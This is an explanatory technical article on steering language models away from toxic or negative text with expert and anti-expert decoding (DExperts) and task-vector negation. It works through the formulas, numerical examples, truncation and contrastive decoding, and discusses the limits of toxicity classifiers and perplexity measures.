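# Steering a generative model away from unwanted behaviour with expert and anti-expert decoding and task-vector negation

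## What are experts, anti-experts and task vectors?

Expert and anti-expert decoding and task-vector negation steer a generative language model away from unwanted behaviour, such as toxic language, invented facts or sycophancy (agreeing with users whatever they say). Both start by training a copy of the model on examples of the unwanted behaviour. Anti-expert decoding runs this copy beside the original during generation, as a guide to which words to avoid. Task-vector negation calculates how the training changed the copy's internal numbers and applies the opposite change to the original. *DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) introduced the decoding method, and *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) introduced negation. For text, both papers relied mainly on GPT-2, a family of models that OpenAI released in 2019 and that is far less capable than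 current systems. Their reported figures are therefore out of date, but the same calculations apply to newer models.

### From logits to text

A language model generates text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Given the text so far, the model computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary, which runs to tens of thousands of entries. These scores are the logits. A logit can be any number, negative ones included, so it cannot serve as a probability as it stands. The softmax function converts the whole set:

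P(v) = exp(z_v) / Σ_u exp(z_u)

Here z_v is the logit of token v, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. Suppose there were only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0. Softmax gives them probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Subtracting 2 from the first logit changes the probabilities to about 0.21, 0.58 and 0.21, so the token that was most likely is now tied for least likely. Adding the same number to all three logits changes nothing, because the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits.

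The program then samples one token at random in proportion to the probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again. Most tokens in the vocabulary would make no sense at a given point. Each has a tiny probability, but there are so many that sampling from the full vocabulary occasionally picks one and spoils the sentence. The usual remedy is to exclude the least likely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens, and nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p (0.9 in Liu and colleagues' experiments).

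The logits depend on the model's weights, the numbers set during training. GPT-2 Large has 774 million weights. Fine-tuning means training an existing model a little further on a smaller, chosen body of text. This changes the weights but not the architecture. The same prompt then yields different logits, and the tokens in the chosen text become more probable. When Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on highly toxic online comments, the share of its outputs that a classifier flagged as toxic rose from 4.8% to 57%.

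### Changing the scores or changing the weights

The two obvious ways to intervene in generation are to alter the logits each time the model produces them and to alter the weights once, before anyone uses the model.

An expert is a model fine-tuned on text that shows the wanted behaviour, and an anti-expert is one fine-tuned on text that shows the unwanted behaviour. At each token, the method subtracts the anti-expert's logits from the expert's, multiplies the difference by α, and adds the result to the base model's logits. Liu and colleagues used comments that human annotators had labelled for a public competition. They trained the anti-expert on about 160,000 comments that at least half of the annotators called toxic, and the expert on 1.4 million that no annotator called toxic. Training the GPT-2 Large anti-expert took an hour and 37 minutes on a single graphics processor.

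The expert has learned to imitate polite online comments. It doesn't need to write well to be useful, because the anti-expert has also learned to imitate online comments, and subtracting one from the other cancels much of what they share. The remaining difference can be subtle. Liu and colleagues give the example of the prompt "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed", after which a toxic model gives more weight to "her" than to "his", though neither word would appear on a list of banned terms.

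A task vector acts on the weights. It is the difference

τ = θ_ft − θ_pre

where θ_pre stands for the weights before fine-tuning and θ_ft for the weights after it. The vector has one entry per weight, so it fits only models with the same architecture. Adding it to the starting model recreates the fine-tuned one; negation subtracts it instead, scaled by a coefficient λ.

Decoding with an expert and an anti-expert means running three models for every token, but it leaves the base model's weights unchanged, and an operator can change α from one request to the next. Task-vector negation produces a single model of the original size, so it adds no computation at generation time. However, it requires access to the weights, and the edit affects everything the model does.

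### Why not simply retrain on clean text?

The natural first idea is to train the model further on harmless text, and this works rather well. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) trained GPT-2 further on about 150,000 non-toxic web documents. When each model continued a harmless prompt 25 times, the original produced at least one toxic continuation 48% of the time, compared with 23% for the retrained model. With toxic prompts, the rate fell only from 88% to 59%. Few of the other methods they tested did better.

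Models were growing quickly, and Liu and colleagues argued in 2021 that retraining them was becoming too expensive for most researchers. Retraining also has to start over for every new attribute. In their view, training on good examples can only move a model towards a behaviour, and it makes no direct use of the information in bad examples.

Two earlier methods steer a large model without changing its weights. *Plug and Play Language Models* (PPLM; Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) uses the gradients of a small classifier to push the model's hidden activations towards the wanted attribute at each token. *GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020) has a smaller model predict each next token twice, under a "wanted" label and an "unwanted" one, and uses Bayes' rule to turn the comparison into a weight for every candidate token. With the largest version of GPT-2, Krause and colleagues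 measured 0.06 seconds per token without steering, 0.095 with GeDi and 3.1 with PPLM. GeDi's contrast between two label-conditioned predictions closely resembles the expert and anti-expert pair, but Liu and colleagues combine the models' scores directly, without estimating a class.

### Automatic toxicity scores and their errors

Researchers can't read hundreds of thousands of outputs, so they use a classifier to grade them. Many of these papers use the Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that gives a short text a score between 0 and 1. Jigsaw counts a comment as toxic if it is so rude or unreasonable that other people would probably quit the conversation.

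The usual protocol comes from Gehman and colleagues, who took 100,000 sentences from the web and used the first half of each as a prompt. A model generates 25 continuations per prompt, and Perspective scores them for toxicity. Average maximum toxicity is the highest of the 25 scores, averaged over prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scores 0.5 or more. Because both measures depend on the worst of 25 continuations, they are far higher than the share of all outputs that are toxic. Liu and colleagues report a toxicity probability of 0.52 for unsteered GPT-2 Large on harmless prompts. Ilharco and colleagues report 4.8% for the same model, but their figure is the share of 1,000 individual samples that another classifier, Detoxify, flagged.

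Gehman and colleagues compared the grader, Perspective, with their own judgements on 100 documents written by people and found 88% agreement. On 100 texts generated by GPT-2, agreement dropped to 80% and the correlation fell from 0.83 to 0.65. The GPT-2 figures are the relevant ones for steering experiments, which grade generated text.

The best-documented error is over-flagging of text that mentions minorities. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) recount in *Bye Bye Perspective API* that in Jigsaw's own early tests, "I am a gay man" scored as toxic merely for naming an identity. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) trace such errors to the training labels in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*. Annotators unfamiliar with African-American English mistake it for abuse, and many toxic comments target minorities, so the words for those groups appear disproportionately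 under the toxic label. Any model that learns from the labels can pick up both patterns, including one retrained on "clean" text, which unlearns the dialect along with the insults. When crowdworkers judged how well continuations kept to the topic, they chose GeDi's over plain GPT-2's only half as often for prompts in African-American English as for prompts in White-aligned English.

Xu and colleagues tested neither anti-experts nor negation, but they took their labels from Civil Comments. Liu and colleagues used the same dataset to build their anti-expert, and Ilharco and colleagues used it to build their toxic task vector, so both very likely have the same flaw.

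Hartmann and colleagues argue that researchers who use the same tool to label their data and grade their models cannot detect the tool's mistakes. They count DExperts among the methods trained on Perspective's labels. Liu and colleagues' description contradicts this, since human annotators labelled their comments and Perspective was used to grade outputs and to filter the data of a rival method. They also had people rate the outputs because they distrusted the classifier. The worry about circularity applies better to the negation experiment, where the task vector was made from Civil Comments and graded with Detoxify, which was trained on Jigsaw competition data that includes Civil Comments.

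Toxicity scores also change when Jigsaw retrains its classifier. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, rescored Gehman and colleagues' prompts in February 2023, after Jigsaw had retrained the classifier without a clear announcement. The number of prompts rated toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676, though the text had not changed. Most of the detoxification methods they rescored kept their relative positions, so comparisons within one paper are safer than comparisons across years. Rescoring this way will soon be impossible, because the service stays active only until December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

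### Fluency, diversity, faithfulness and control tasks

Toxicity scores mean little without a measure of how much the steering damaged the model's other abilities. Ilharco and colleagues trained GPT-2 with the training objective reversed to make toxic comments less probable. The share of toxic outputs fell to zero, but GPT-2 completely lost its ability to model ordinary English.

Fluency is how natural and grammatical the text reads. Dathathri and colleagues asked annotators to rate it from 1 to 5, while Liu and colleagues asked them to choose the more fluent of two continuations. Output perplexity, which measures how unlikely the text is according to a separate language model, is easier to obtain but only a rough substitute for human ratings. In one sentiment experiment by Dathathri and colleagues, steering left output perplexity almost unchanged (42.1 before, 41.8 after), but human fluency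 ratings fell from 3.54 to 2.79.

Diversity is how much the outputs vary. The standard measure, Dist-n, is the number of distinct sequences of n words or tokens divided by the length of the text. The result depends on which outputs are pooled. Liu and colleagues computed Dist-n over the 25 continuations of each prompt, while Dathathri and colleagues computed it over all the samples for an attribute.

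Faithfulness applies when a model works from a source, as in summarising. Generated text is faithful if it states only what the source supports. Faithful text can still be false, since a faithful summary of a mistaken article repeats the mistake. Researchers measure faithfulness with human annotators, classifiers that test whether the source implies each statement, or another language model as judge. *Beyond Factual Accuracy* (2026), for example, reports a faithfulness score among its measures and uses Gemini-2.5-Pro as its judge. A response that copies its source word for word tends to look faithful, so careful studies also track extractiveness, the extent of such copying.

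A control task is one on which steering should not change the model's performance. For image classifiers, Ilharco and colleagues used accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For GPT-2, they used perplexity on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

### Two quantities called perplexity

The word "perplexity" has now appeared in two roles. The formula is the same in both:

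perplexity = exp(−average of log P(token | earlier tokens))

A perplexity of 20 means that, on average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Output perplexity is a separate model's perplexity on text generated by the steered model, while control perplexity is the edited model's perplexity on text written by people.

Liu and colleagues, like most who work on decoding, report output perplexity, with GPT-2 XL as the separate model. Ilharco and colleagues report control perplexity but, confusingly, also describe it as a measure of fluency. Unsteered GPT-2 Large scores 25.45 in the first paper and 16.4 in the second. Steering raises these figures to 32.41 for the largest expert and anti-expert pair and 16.9 for negation. The two rises, about seven points and half a point, can't be compared because the papers measure different things. Ilharco and colleagues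 also limited the rise by reporting the largest λ that kept it within 0.5.

The two quantities can differ enormously. Liu and colleagues measured an output perplexity of about 60 for GeDi at its recommended strength. Xu and colleagues ran GeDi on a smaller GPT-2 and computed perplexity on human-written tweets. They got nearly infinite values at the same strength and had to reduce it a hundredfold. Both results can be right, because strong steering drives the probability of some tokens almost to zero. One such token in a human-written text is enough to make the average huge, but the steered model's own output will rarely contain one. Truncation has an even stronger effect because it sets probabilities to exactly zero, which may help explain why decoding papers prefer to measure output perplexity.

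Control perplexity also depends on which human text is used. Xu and colleagues found that PPLM raised it by a factor of 2.1 on non-toxic tweets in White-aligned English and 4.3 on tweets that mention minority identities. A small rise on Wikipedia articles therefore doesn't show how much the same edit would raise perplexity on those tweets.

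## How does an expert and anti-expert contrast change the next word?

Expert and anti-expert decoding rescales the base model's probabilities at every step. A token gains if the expert gives it a higher probability than the anti-expert does, and loses if the anti-expert gives it the higher one. Liu and colleagues state the rule in logits. With z for the base model's logits, z⁺ for the expert's and z⁻ for the anti-expert's, the next token is a random draw from

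P̃ = softmax(z + α(z⁺ − z⁻))

where α is the steering strength. At α = 0 the base model's distribution comes back unchanged. The subtraction works token by token, so the models must share a vocabulary. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) states the same condition for the closely related rule it uses.

### From logits to a ratio of probabilities

Taking the log of the softmax formula gives

log P(v) = z(v) − C

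where C is the log of the formula's denominator. It depends on the text so far but not on the token v. The expert and the anti-expert have constants of their own, C⁺ and C⁻. Substituting for all three sets of logits gives

z(v) + α(z⁺(v) − z⁻(v)) = log P(v) + α[log P⁺(v) − log P⁻(v)] + C + α(C⁺ − C⁻)

The terms in C are the same for every token, so they drop out. Exponentiating the rest gives the second form of the rule:

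P̃(v) ∝ P(v) · (P⁺(v) / P⁻(v))^α

The sign ∝ means that the results still need dividing by their total, so that they add up to 1.

The effect of the contrast on a word depends only on the ratio of the expert's probability for that word to the anti-expert's. Merchant and Levy (2025), in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, use the same rule to make a model forget financial events, and they distinguish three cases. A ratio near 1 leaves the base model's probability as it was, a ratio well above 1 raises it, and a ratio well below 1 lowers it. A word such as "the" is equally common in toxic and polite comments, so the contrast barely changes its probability.

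The constants cancel only if the same adjustment is applied to every token. *DoubtLess* (2026) shortens a model's reasoning by adding the difference between the logits of a brief reasoner and a verbose one, then restores the original logits of the two special tokens that end the reasoning and the text. The constants therefore no longer cancel in the odds of those two tokens against other candidates. At nine positions in ten, this changed those odds by a factor of between 0.54 and 3.58. By the same derivation, if the sampler divides the logits by a temperature T, the exponent on the ratio becomes α/T, so halving the temperature doubles the exponent.

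### A worked example

Liu and colleagues used α = 2 for toxicity. Suppose there are three candidate tokens, of which C is the toxic one.

| Token | Base P | Expert P⁺ | Anti-expert P⁻ | (P⁺/P⁻)² | P · (P⁺/P⁻)² | Steered probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 2.78 | 1.389 | 0.535 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 4.00 | 1.200 | 0.462 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.008 | 0.003 |

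The products in the sixth column add up to about 2.597, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. The probability of C falls from 0.2 to about 0.003, far below the 0.1 that the expert gives it, so the steered model isn't simply copying the expert's probabilities.

The contrast also changes the balance between the two harmless tokens. B gains on A because its ratio is 2 and A's is 1.67. At α = 5, B would be ahead of A, 0.60 to 0.40. As α grows further, the token with the highest ratio approaches a probability of 1, whatever probability the base model gave it. This is one reason an operator can't keep raising α for extra safety.

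### Why "product of experts"?

Liu and colleagues describe their method as a product of experts. The term comes from Hinton's *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence* (2002), which proposed combining several models by multiplying their probabilities and rescaling the results to add up to 1. Averaging, the more familiar way to combine models, gives 0.5, 0.35 and 0.15 for the base model and the expert in the example, whereas multiplying gives 0.64, 0.31 and 0.05. In a product, a low probability from one model is enough to make a token unlikely, so each model can rule out tokens that violate its own constraint. An average also can't be more sharply peaked than the most sharply peaked distribution in it.

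Hinton's definition allows dividing by the anti-expert even though 1/P⁻ is not a probability, because a factor only has to be positive. In his sense, every factor is an "expert", including the base model, while DExperts uses the word for one particular fine-tuned model.

DExperts matches Hinton's formula exactly for a single token but not for a whole text. A product over whole texts would be rescaled once, across every possible text, which is far too many to compute. DExperts rescales at each token instead. If a sentence reaches a point where every plausible next word is toxic, all the products are small, but rescaling makes them add up to 1 again, and the sampler picks one of the toxic words. A product over whole texts would have made the earlier words leading there less likely. DExperts avoids those earlier words only if the expert and the anti-expert already disagree about them.

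Multiplying probabilities may look arbitrary, but there is another route to the same formula. *Controlled Text Generation via Language Model Arithmetic* (2023) starts from the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and looks for the distribution that minimises a weighted sum of divergences from several models. With weights of 1, α and −α, the quantity to minimise is

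KL(P̃‖P) + α·KL(P̃‖P⁺) − α·KL(P̃‖P⁻)

and the DExperts distribution is the exact solution. It is the best compromise between staying close to the base model, moving close to the expert and moving away from the anti-expert, if one accepts this way of measuring distance.

*Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training* (2025) interprets the ratio as a reward. When reinforcement learning trains a model with a penalty for diverging from the untrained model, the log of the ratio between the trained and untrained models' probabilities is, at the optimum, proportional to the reward plus a constant. Adding that log ratio to another model's logits therefore steers that model towards text the same reward favours. The reward interpretation is only an analogy for DExperts, because Liu and colleagues trained their models to imitate comments, without any reward.

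### Odd tokens and truncation

Each probability in an ordinary product is at most 1, so a token with a tiny base probability can become the most likely only if the other tokens' scores shrink too. Dividing by P⁻ removes that limit, because the ratio can be very large when P⁻ is close to zero.

If we add a fourth token, D, that makes no sense in the sentence, the base model and the expert might both give it a probability of 0.001, and the anti-expert 0.00001. (The base probabilities now add up to 1.001, which doesn't affect the result.) The ratio of expert to anti-expert is 100, its square is 10,000, and multiplying by the base probability of 0.001 gives 10. The other three tokens total only 2.597, so D takes about 79% of the probability. D is a counterexample to Liu and colleagues' claim that a token comes out likely only if both the base model and the expert give it a high probability. Their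 claim holds only once such tokens have been removed.

Odd tokens are a practical problem because fine-tuning data contains few examples of most rare tokens. Whether a model gives one of them a probability of 0.001 or 0.00001 may be largely accidental, and a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens gives this many chances to happen. *PromptCD* (2026), which contrasts one model's predictions under a positive and a negative prompt, calls the problem "amateur correction".

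Liu and colleagues solve this by truncating before they add the contrast. They find the base model's top-k or nucleus set, then change the base logits of all other tokens to minus infinity. Adding a finite contrast leaves those logits at minus infinity, and softmax turns them into probabilities of zero, so the contrast can't bring an excluded token back. In the example, a nucleus of 0.9 keeps A, B and C. D's probability becomes zero, and the others return to 0.535, 0.462 and 0.003.

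The program has to apply the nucleus rule before the contrast. If it applied the same rule afterwards, D would come first with 0.79 and A second with 0.11. Together they pass 0.9, so the rule would keep D, the nonsense token, and discard B, a good one.

However, truncation can prevent the contrast from removing an unwanted word. If the base model gives a slur a probability of 0.95, a nucleus of 0.9 contains only that slur, and the program outputs it whatever the anti-expert's logits are. A wider candidate set would include more alternatives for the contrast to favour, but also more odd tokens.

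Merchant and Levy also test another way to avoid the odd-token problem. The rule forbids the k tokens that the model trained on unwanted material favours most over its counterpart, and leaves the other logits unchanged. Because it doesn't multiply any probability by a ratio, a rare token can't suddenly dominate. However, it always removes k tokens, even when none of them is objectionable.

### Contrastive decoding and what happens without truncation

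The best-known demonstration that truncation matters comes from a method with no fine-tuned models at all. Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, contrast a large model with a much smaller one from the same family, which they call the amateur. Small models repeat themselves and drift off topic more than large ones do, so the amateur serves as a ready-made anti-expert for bad writing. Its score for a token is

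log P_large(v) − log P_amateur(v)

and a search procedure looks for the continuation with the highest total score.

Li and colleagues checked this idea on text based on Wikipedia articles. The large model alone gave repetitive text a log-probability of −0.79 per token and human-written text −3.20, so a search for the most probable text would favour repetition. The contrastive score reversed the order, with 0.21 for the repetitive text and 0.62 for the human-written text.

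The score can favour very unlikely tokens and rank obvious ones too low. In one example, where the right next token is "1961", the large model gives "NetMessage" a probability of only 3 in a billion. That is roughly 40,000 times its probability under the amateur, so "NetMessage" gets the highest score. After "unic", both models give the ending of "unicorn" a probability of about 0.99. The difference between the log probabilities is almost zero, so the right token scores lower than many bad ones.

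The remedy for both is the adaptive plausibility constraint, which keeps only tokens that satisfy

P_large(v) ≥ c · max P_large

where the maximum is the probability of the most likely token. Li and colleagues set the cut-off c to 0.1. (They write it as α, but it has nothing to do with steering strength.) After "unic" the constraint leaves a single candidate, and the contrast can do no harm. When the large model is unsure, many tokens pass. The constraint remains in wide use, and experiments in *LoopCD* (2026) still set the cut-off at 0.1.

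Li and colleagues tested how much the constraint contributed by removing it, using the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL as the large model. Their main quality measure was MAUVE, which compares a collection of generated texts with a collection of human ones on a scale from 0 to 1, where higher is better. Without the constraint, MAUVE fell from 0.92 to 0.01. Perplexity rose from about 18 to about 200,000, and a score for staying on topic fell from 0.69 to 0.23. Diversity rose from 0.89 to the maximum of 1.0 because strings of random tokens never repeat themselves.

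The same change would probably do less damage to DExperts, which keeps the base probability P(v) as a separate factor and samples from the result. Li and colleagues' score contains only the ratio, and their method searches for the highest score. Still, the example with token D shows that a moderate α is enough to cause problems.

A constraint this strong might improve text by itself. O'Brien and Lewis (2023), in *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested this on school mathematics problems by keeping the constraint and switching off the contrast. Single answers were better than with plain sampling, because removing unlikely tokens brings sampling closer to always picking the most likely one. With a majority vote over many answers, the full method helped but the constraint alone did not. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations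 in MLLMs* (2026) and *CONCOR* (2026) examine the constraint's effect in models that answer questions about images, where the concern is invented facts.

### Steering with the anti-expert alone

DExperts also works without a separate expert. Liu and colleagues let the base model take the expert's place, so that z⁺ = z, and the rule becomes

P̃ = softmax((1 + α)z − αz⁻)

or, in probabilities, P̃ ∝ P^(1+α) / (P⁻)^α. This needs two models instead of three, and no examples of good behaviour. With the numbers from the worked example and α = 2, the products are 0.125/0.09 for A, 0.027/0.04 for B and 0.008/0.25 for C. After rescaling, the probabilities are about 0.663, 0.322 and 0.015.

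The toxic token is still rare, though about five times as likely as with the full pair. The ratio of A to B has also risen, from 1.67 in the base model to 2.06, because the factor (1 + α) multiplies the base logits by 3, just as lowering the temperature to a third would. If the anti-expert gave all three tokens the same probability, the result would be 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05, a much sharper distribution than the base model's, even though the anti-expert added no information. If an expert and anti-expert both gave all three tokens the same probability, they would cancel out and leave the base distribution unchanged.

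Sharpening is strongest when the anti-expert's distribution is flatter than the base model's. If the two distributions were identical, the formula would return the base model's probabilities.

O'Brien and Lewis rewrote contrastive decoding in this form and noted that it matches DExperts with one model serving as both base and expert. Their version restores P(v) as a separate factor and makes the strength adjustable. Li and colleagues' original score is the limit as α goes to infinity. On the mathematics problems, the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA answered 51.0% correctly with no contrast, 57.7% at a strength of 0.25, 56.8% at 0.5 and 44.6% at 1. Current models have long since surpassed these scores, but the results show that a contrast that helps at one strength can hurt at a somewhat higher one.

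The formula can also be written as z + α(z − z⁻), which extends the line from the anti-expert's logits to the base model's by α times its length. Chang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining and Improving Contrastive Decoding*, use this to explain why contrasting a large model with a small one helps. If a token's logit changes steadily as models grow, extending the line predicts the logit of a larger model. By their formula, contrasting a model of 6.9 billion parameters with one of 70 million at α = 1 approximates a model of about 680 billion.

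Extending the difference between two models in a straight line can overshoot. In one of Chang and colleagues' examples, the clues in a question point to "Bees", and both models give that answer a high probability, but only the larger model also gives some weight to "Invertebrates". The contrast extends that increase until "Invertebrates" overtakes "Bees". Chang and colleagues note that truncation reduces this problem but doesn't solve it, and the worked example shows why. A token with a probability of 0.06 under both the base model and the expert passes Li and colleagues' cut-off of 0.05, which is a tenth of A's 0.5. If the anti-expert gives that token 0.006, it ends up with about 70% of the probability under the full DExperts rule.

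Extrapolation can make a behaviour more frequent as well as less. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) uses a fine-tuned model as the anti-expert when the fine-tuning had suppressed a failure. Moving away from that model should make the failure more frequent, and so easier to study. The paper also reports that the same α produces a different shift for each fine-tuned model, so α values aren't comparable across anti-experts. KL divergence from the base model is a better common scale. Across six fine-tuned versions of one model, failure rates were roughly similar at the same KL divergence.

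### Why the expert should come from the same domain

The expert and the anti-expert both learned from online comments, so the style they share cancels in the ratio.

A harmless word typical of comment sections might have a probability of 0.01 in the base model, which is trained on many kinds of web pages, and 0.05 in both comment models. With the full pair, the ratio is 1 and the word keeps its weight. With the anti-expert alone, the ratio is 0.01/0.05, so at α = 2 the weight falls to a twenty-fifth. The weight of a formal word with a probability of 0.05 in the base model and 0.01 in the anti-expert rises by a factor of 25. Neither word is related to toxicity, but their weights change because the anti-expert alone steers the text away from everything that distinguishes online comments from the base model's usual output, including toxicity.

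This fits what Liu and colleagues found when they dropped the expert. The text was still much less toxic than the base model's, but it was less varied and had clearly higher perplexity than with the full pair. They attributed this decline to a less effective contrast. Sharpening alone can explain the lack of variety, but it would normally lower perplexity, since a sharper distribution favours predictable words. The higher perplexity therefore probably comes from the mismatch in style.

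The same reasoning applies to any difference between the two models. Chang and colleagues give the example of a small model whose training data makes it mention Biden more often, relative to Trump, than the large model does. Subtracting the small model pushes the output towards Trump, even when the right answer is Biden.

With chat models, the format of the answer can distort the contrast. Merchant and Levy asked a large model for a numbered list of stocks. If a small model predicts a ticker symbol after "1." and the large model is about to write a company name, the difference in logits may be mostly noise. If only one of the two small models shares the large model's format, the difference reflects formatting rather than the knowledge they want to remove. To prevent this, they trained both small models on questions and answers that the large model had generated, so that all three would write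 in the same way.

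## How much toxic text does the contrast prevent, and what does it cost in fluency?

In their main 2021 experiment, Liu and colleagues steered GPT-2 Large with a full expert and anti-expert pair. This cut the model's toxicity probability from 0.520 to 0.128 but raised output perplexity from 25.45 to 32.41. They used 10,000 random prompts from the non-toxic part of *RealToxicityPrompts* to measure how often a user who writes nothing offensive gets offensive text back. For each prompt they sampled 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens, with α = 2 and nucleus sampling at p = 0.9.

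| Method | Average maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Output perplexity | Dist-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, unsteered | 0.527 | 0.520 | 25.45 | 0.85 |
| PPLM (1,000 prompts only) | 0.520 | 0.518 | 32.58 | 0.86 |
| Non-toxic expert by itself | 0.485 | 0.464 | 40.61 | 0.86 |
| Retraining on clean web text | 0.428 | 0.360 | 31.21 | 0.84 |
| GeDi | 0.363 | 0.217 | 60.03 | 0.83 |
| Anti-expert only | 0.352 | 0.191 | 52.02 | 0.73 |
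| Expert and anti-expert | 0.314 | 0.128 | 32.41 | 0.84 |

The retrained model has about the same perplexity as the expert and anti-expert pair but nearly three times the toxicity probability. Sampling from the non-toxic expert alone hardly reduces toxicity, so the pair's gain comes from contrasting the two models. The anti-expert alone beats GeDi on toxicity, but it doubles the perplexity, and its 25 continuations are more similar to one another.

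The PPLM row looks odd. Liu and colleagues found that PPLM had almost no effect, but *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) quotes an earlier result from Gehman and colleagues in which PPLM lowered GPT-2's toxicity from 0.48 to 0.17 on non-toxic prompts. Liu and colleagues tuned PPLM on only twenty prompts because it is so slow, so their method's lead over it is probably exaggerated.

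If every prompt carried the same risk, a toxicity probability of 0.520 over 25 continuations would mean roughly one toxic continuation in 35, and 0.128 would mean one in 180. Prompts differ in risk, so the true rates are somewhat higher. These rates matter for the human ratings because crowdworkers compared random continuations, not the worst of 25. Three workers judged each pair for toxicity, fluency and topicality, and could call it a tie. They chose the steered text as less toxic than GPT-2's 10% more often than the reverse. In most pairs neither text can have been very toxic, which helps explain why this difference is modest compared with the fourfold reduction in toxicity probability. They rated the two models equal on fluency.

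The method also needs little data. Liu and colleagues retrained the expert and the anti-expert on five dataset sizes. The smallest gave each model 40,960 tokens, or about 650 comments, which is less than 0.4% of the full toxic dataset. Training on it took about three minutes, and the steered output was about as toxic as GeDi's. More data reduced toxicity further, but a few hundred examples could be enough for someone to build a usable anti-expert for their own definition of harmful language.

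Filtering finished text is a much cruder method, but it may work as well. Welbl and colleagues had a 1.4-billion-parameter model write up to four continuations, stopped at the first one that a separate toxicity classifier passed, and otherwise kept the least toxic. Toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts fell from 0.44 to 0.05. That proportional drop is about twice as large as in the DExperts experiment, though the comparison is rough because the base model and its training data differ. The filter requires up to four generations per output, while the full contrast runs three models per token. The filter is less effective when the prompt itself is toxic (0.87 to 0.31), a case that Liu and colleagues didn't test.

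### Sentiment, and where the anti-expert alone fails

Most text isn't toxic, so steering away from toxicity is nearly enough to avoid it. Sentiment is harder to steer because text that isn't negative may be neutral rather than positive. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned one GPT-2 Large on 4,963 positive film reviews and another on 4,650 negative ones, then used them as expert and anti-expert. A positive α steers towards positive text, and a negative α swaps their roles.

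They sorted prompts from the web by how many of unsteered GPT-2's 25 continuations were positive. Neutral prompts had 12 or 13, negative prompts had none, and positive prompts had 24 or 25. The table gives the results of steering towards positive text.

| Method | Positive, after neutral prompts | Positive, after negative prompts | Output perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, unsteered | 50.0% | 0% | 29.28 |
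| Anti-expert only (α = 2) | 60.7% | 4.43% | 46.00 |
| Retraining on positive web text | 77.2% | 14.2% | 30.52 |
| GeDi | 86.0% | 26.8% | 58.41 |
| Positive expert by itself | 79.8% | 43.8% | 64.32 |
| Expert and anti-expert (α = 3.2) | 94.5% | 36.42% | 45.83 |

The anti-expert alone can't steer a negative prompt to a positive continuation. The comparison with the pair isn't quite even, because the anti-expert ran at a lower α, but the two had almost the same perplexity, and a higher α would have made the anti-expert's output even less fluent. The formula suggests that the method fails because using the base model in place of the expert sharpens the base model's own distribution, which favours gloomy words after a gloomy prompt. The only counteracting effect is that the rule penalises words to which the anti-expert assigns a higher probability than the base model does.

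The positive expert alone does better on negative prompts than the expert and anti-expert together, but its text is less fluent. Liu and colleagues observed that it steers nearly everything towards films, which explains its perplexity of 64.

Steering towards negative text was easier than steering towards positive text. After positive prompts, it cut the share of positive continuations from 99% to 36%, so nearly two-thirds were negative. Steering the other way, after negative prompts, made just over a third positive. Liu and colleagues guess that a cheerful passage is easier to turn gloomy than a gloomy one is to turn cheerful.

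The classifier behind these percentages was trained on the same collection of film reviews as the experts, so its scores may reflect film-review vocabulary as well as sentiment. The human ratings make it unlikely that this explains the whole effect. When the task was to turn positive prompts negative, crowdworkers preferred the pair's output to that of plain GPT-2 and three other methods 62% to 78% of the time. GeDi came close on sentiment, but its output was much less fluent and much less on topic.

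Liu and colleagues also varied α from −3.4 to 3.4 on 1,000 neutral prompts and plotted sentiment against output perplexity, a measure of fluency. The curve is smooth, with no sudden loss of fluency. They settled on 3.2 because the curve was flattening there, so each further loss of fluency produced a smaller change in sentiment. The toxicity curve, for α between 1.0 and 2.2, has a similar shape.

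A smooth curve lets an operator choose a strength, but it doesn't determine which one is right. In one example, Liu and colleagues gave the models a suggestive prompt about a woman watching a man. The continuation at α = 1 still included the phrase "like a good girlfriend should", while the one at α = 2 described the man playing drums on a rooftop patio.

### Did the text stay fluent?

Liu and colleagues say that their method gives control "without sacrificing generation fluency or diversity". The claim about diversity holds for the full pair, whose Dist-3 is 0.84 against 0.85 for unsteered GPT-2. The evidence on fluency is mixed, since output perplexity rose by 27% but human raters noticed no difference. The two measures conflicted more in the sentiment experiment, where raters found the text steered from negative to positive more fluent than GPT-2's own, although perplexity for positive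 steering was 45.83 against GPT-2's 29.28.

Part of the explanation is that perplexity depends on which model computes it. GPT-2 XL learned from the same data as GPT-2 Large, so it assigns higher perplexity to text that departs from that family's usual patterns, and steering is meant to cause such departures. In *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, Saglam and Kalogerias (2026) scored the same unsteered GPT-2 Large text with two models. Its perplexity was 4.13 under GPT-2 XL and 5.07 under Qwen3-14B, a later model from another family. (Both values are low because they sampled the text at a temperature of 0.1, which favours predictable words.) Changing the scoring model therefore raised perplexity by 23%, nearly as much as the 27% rise from steering.

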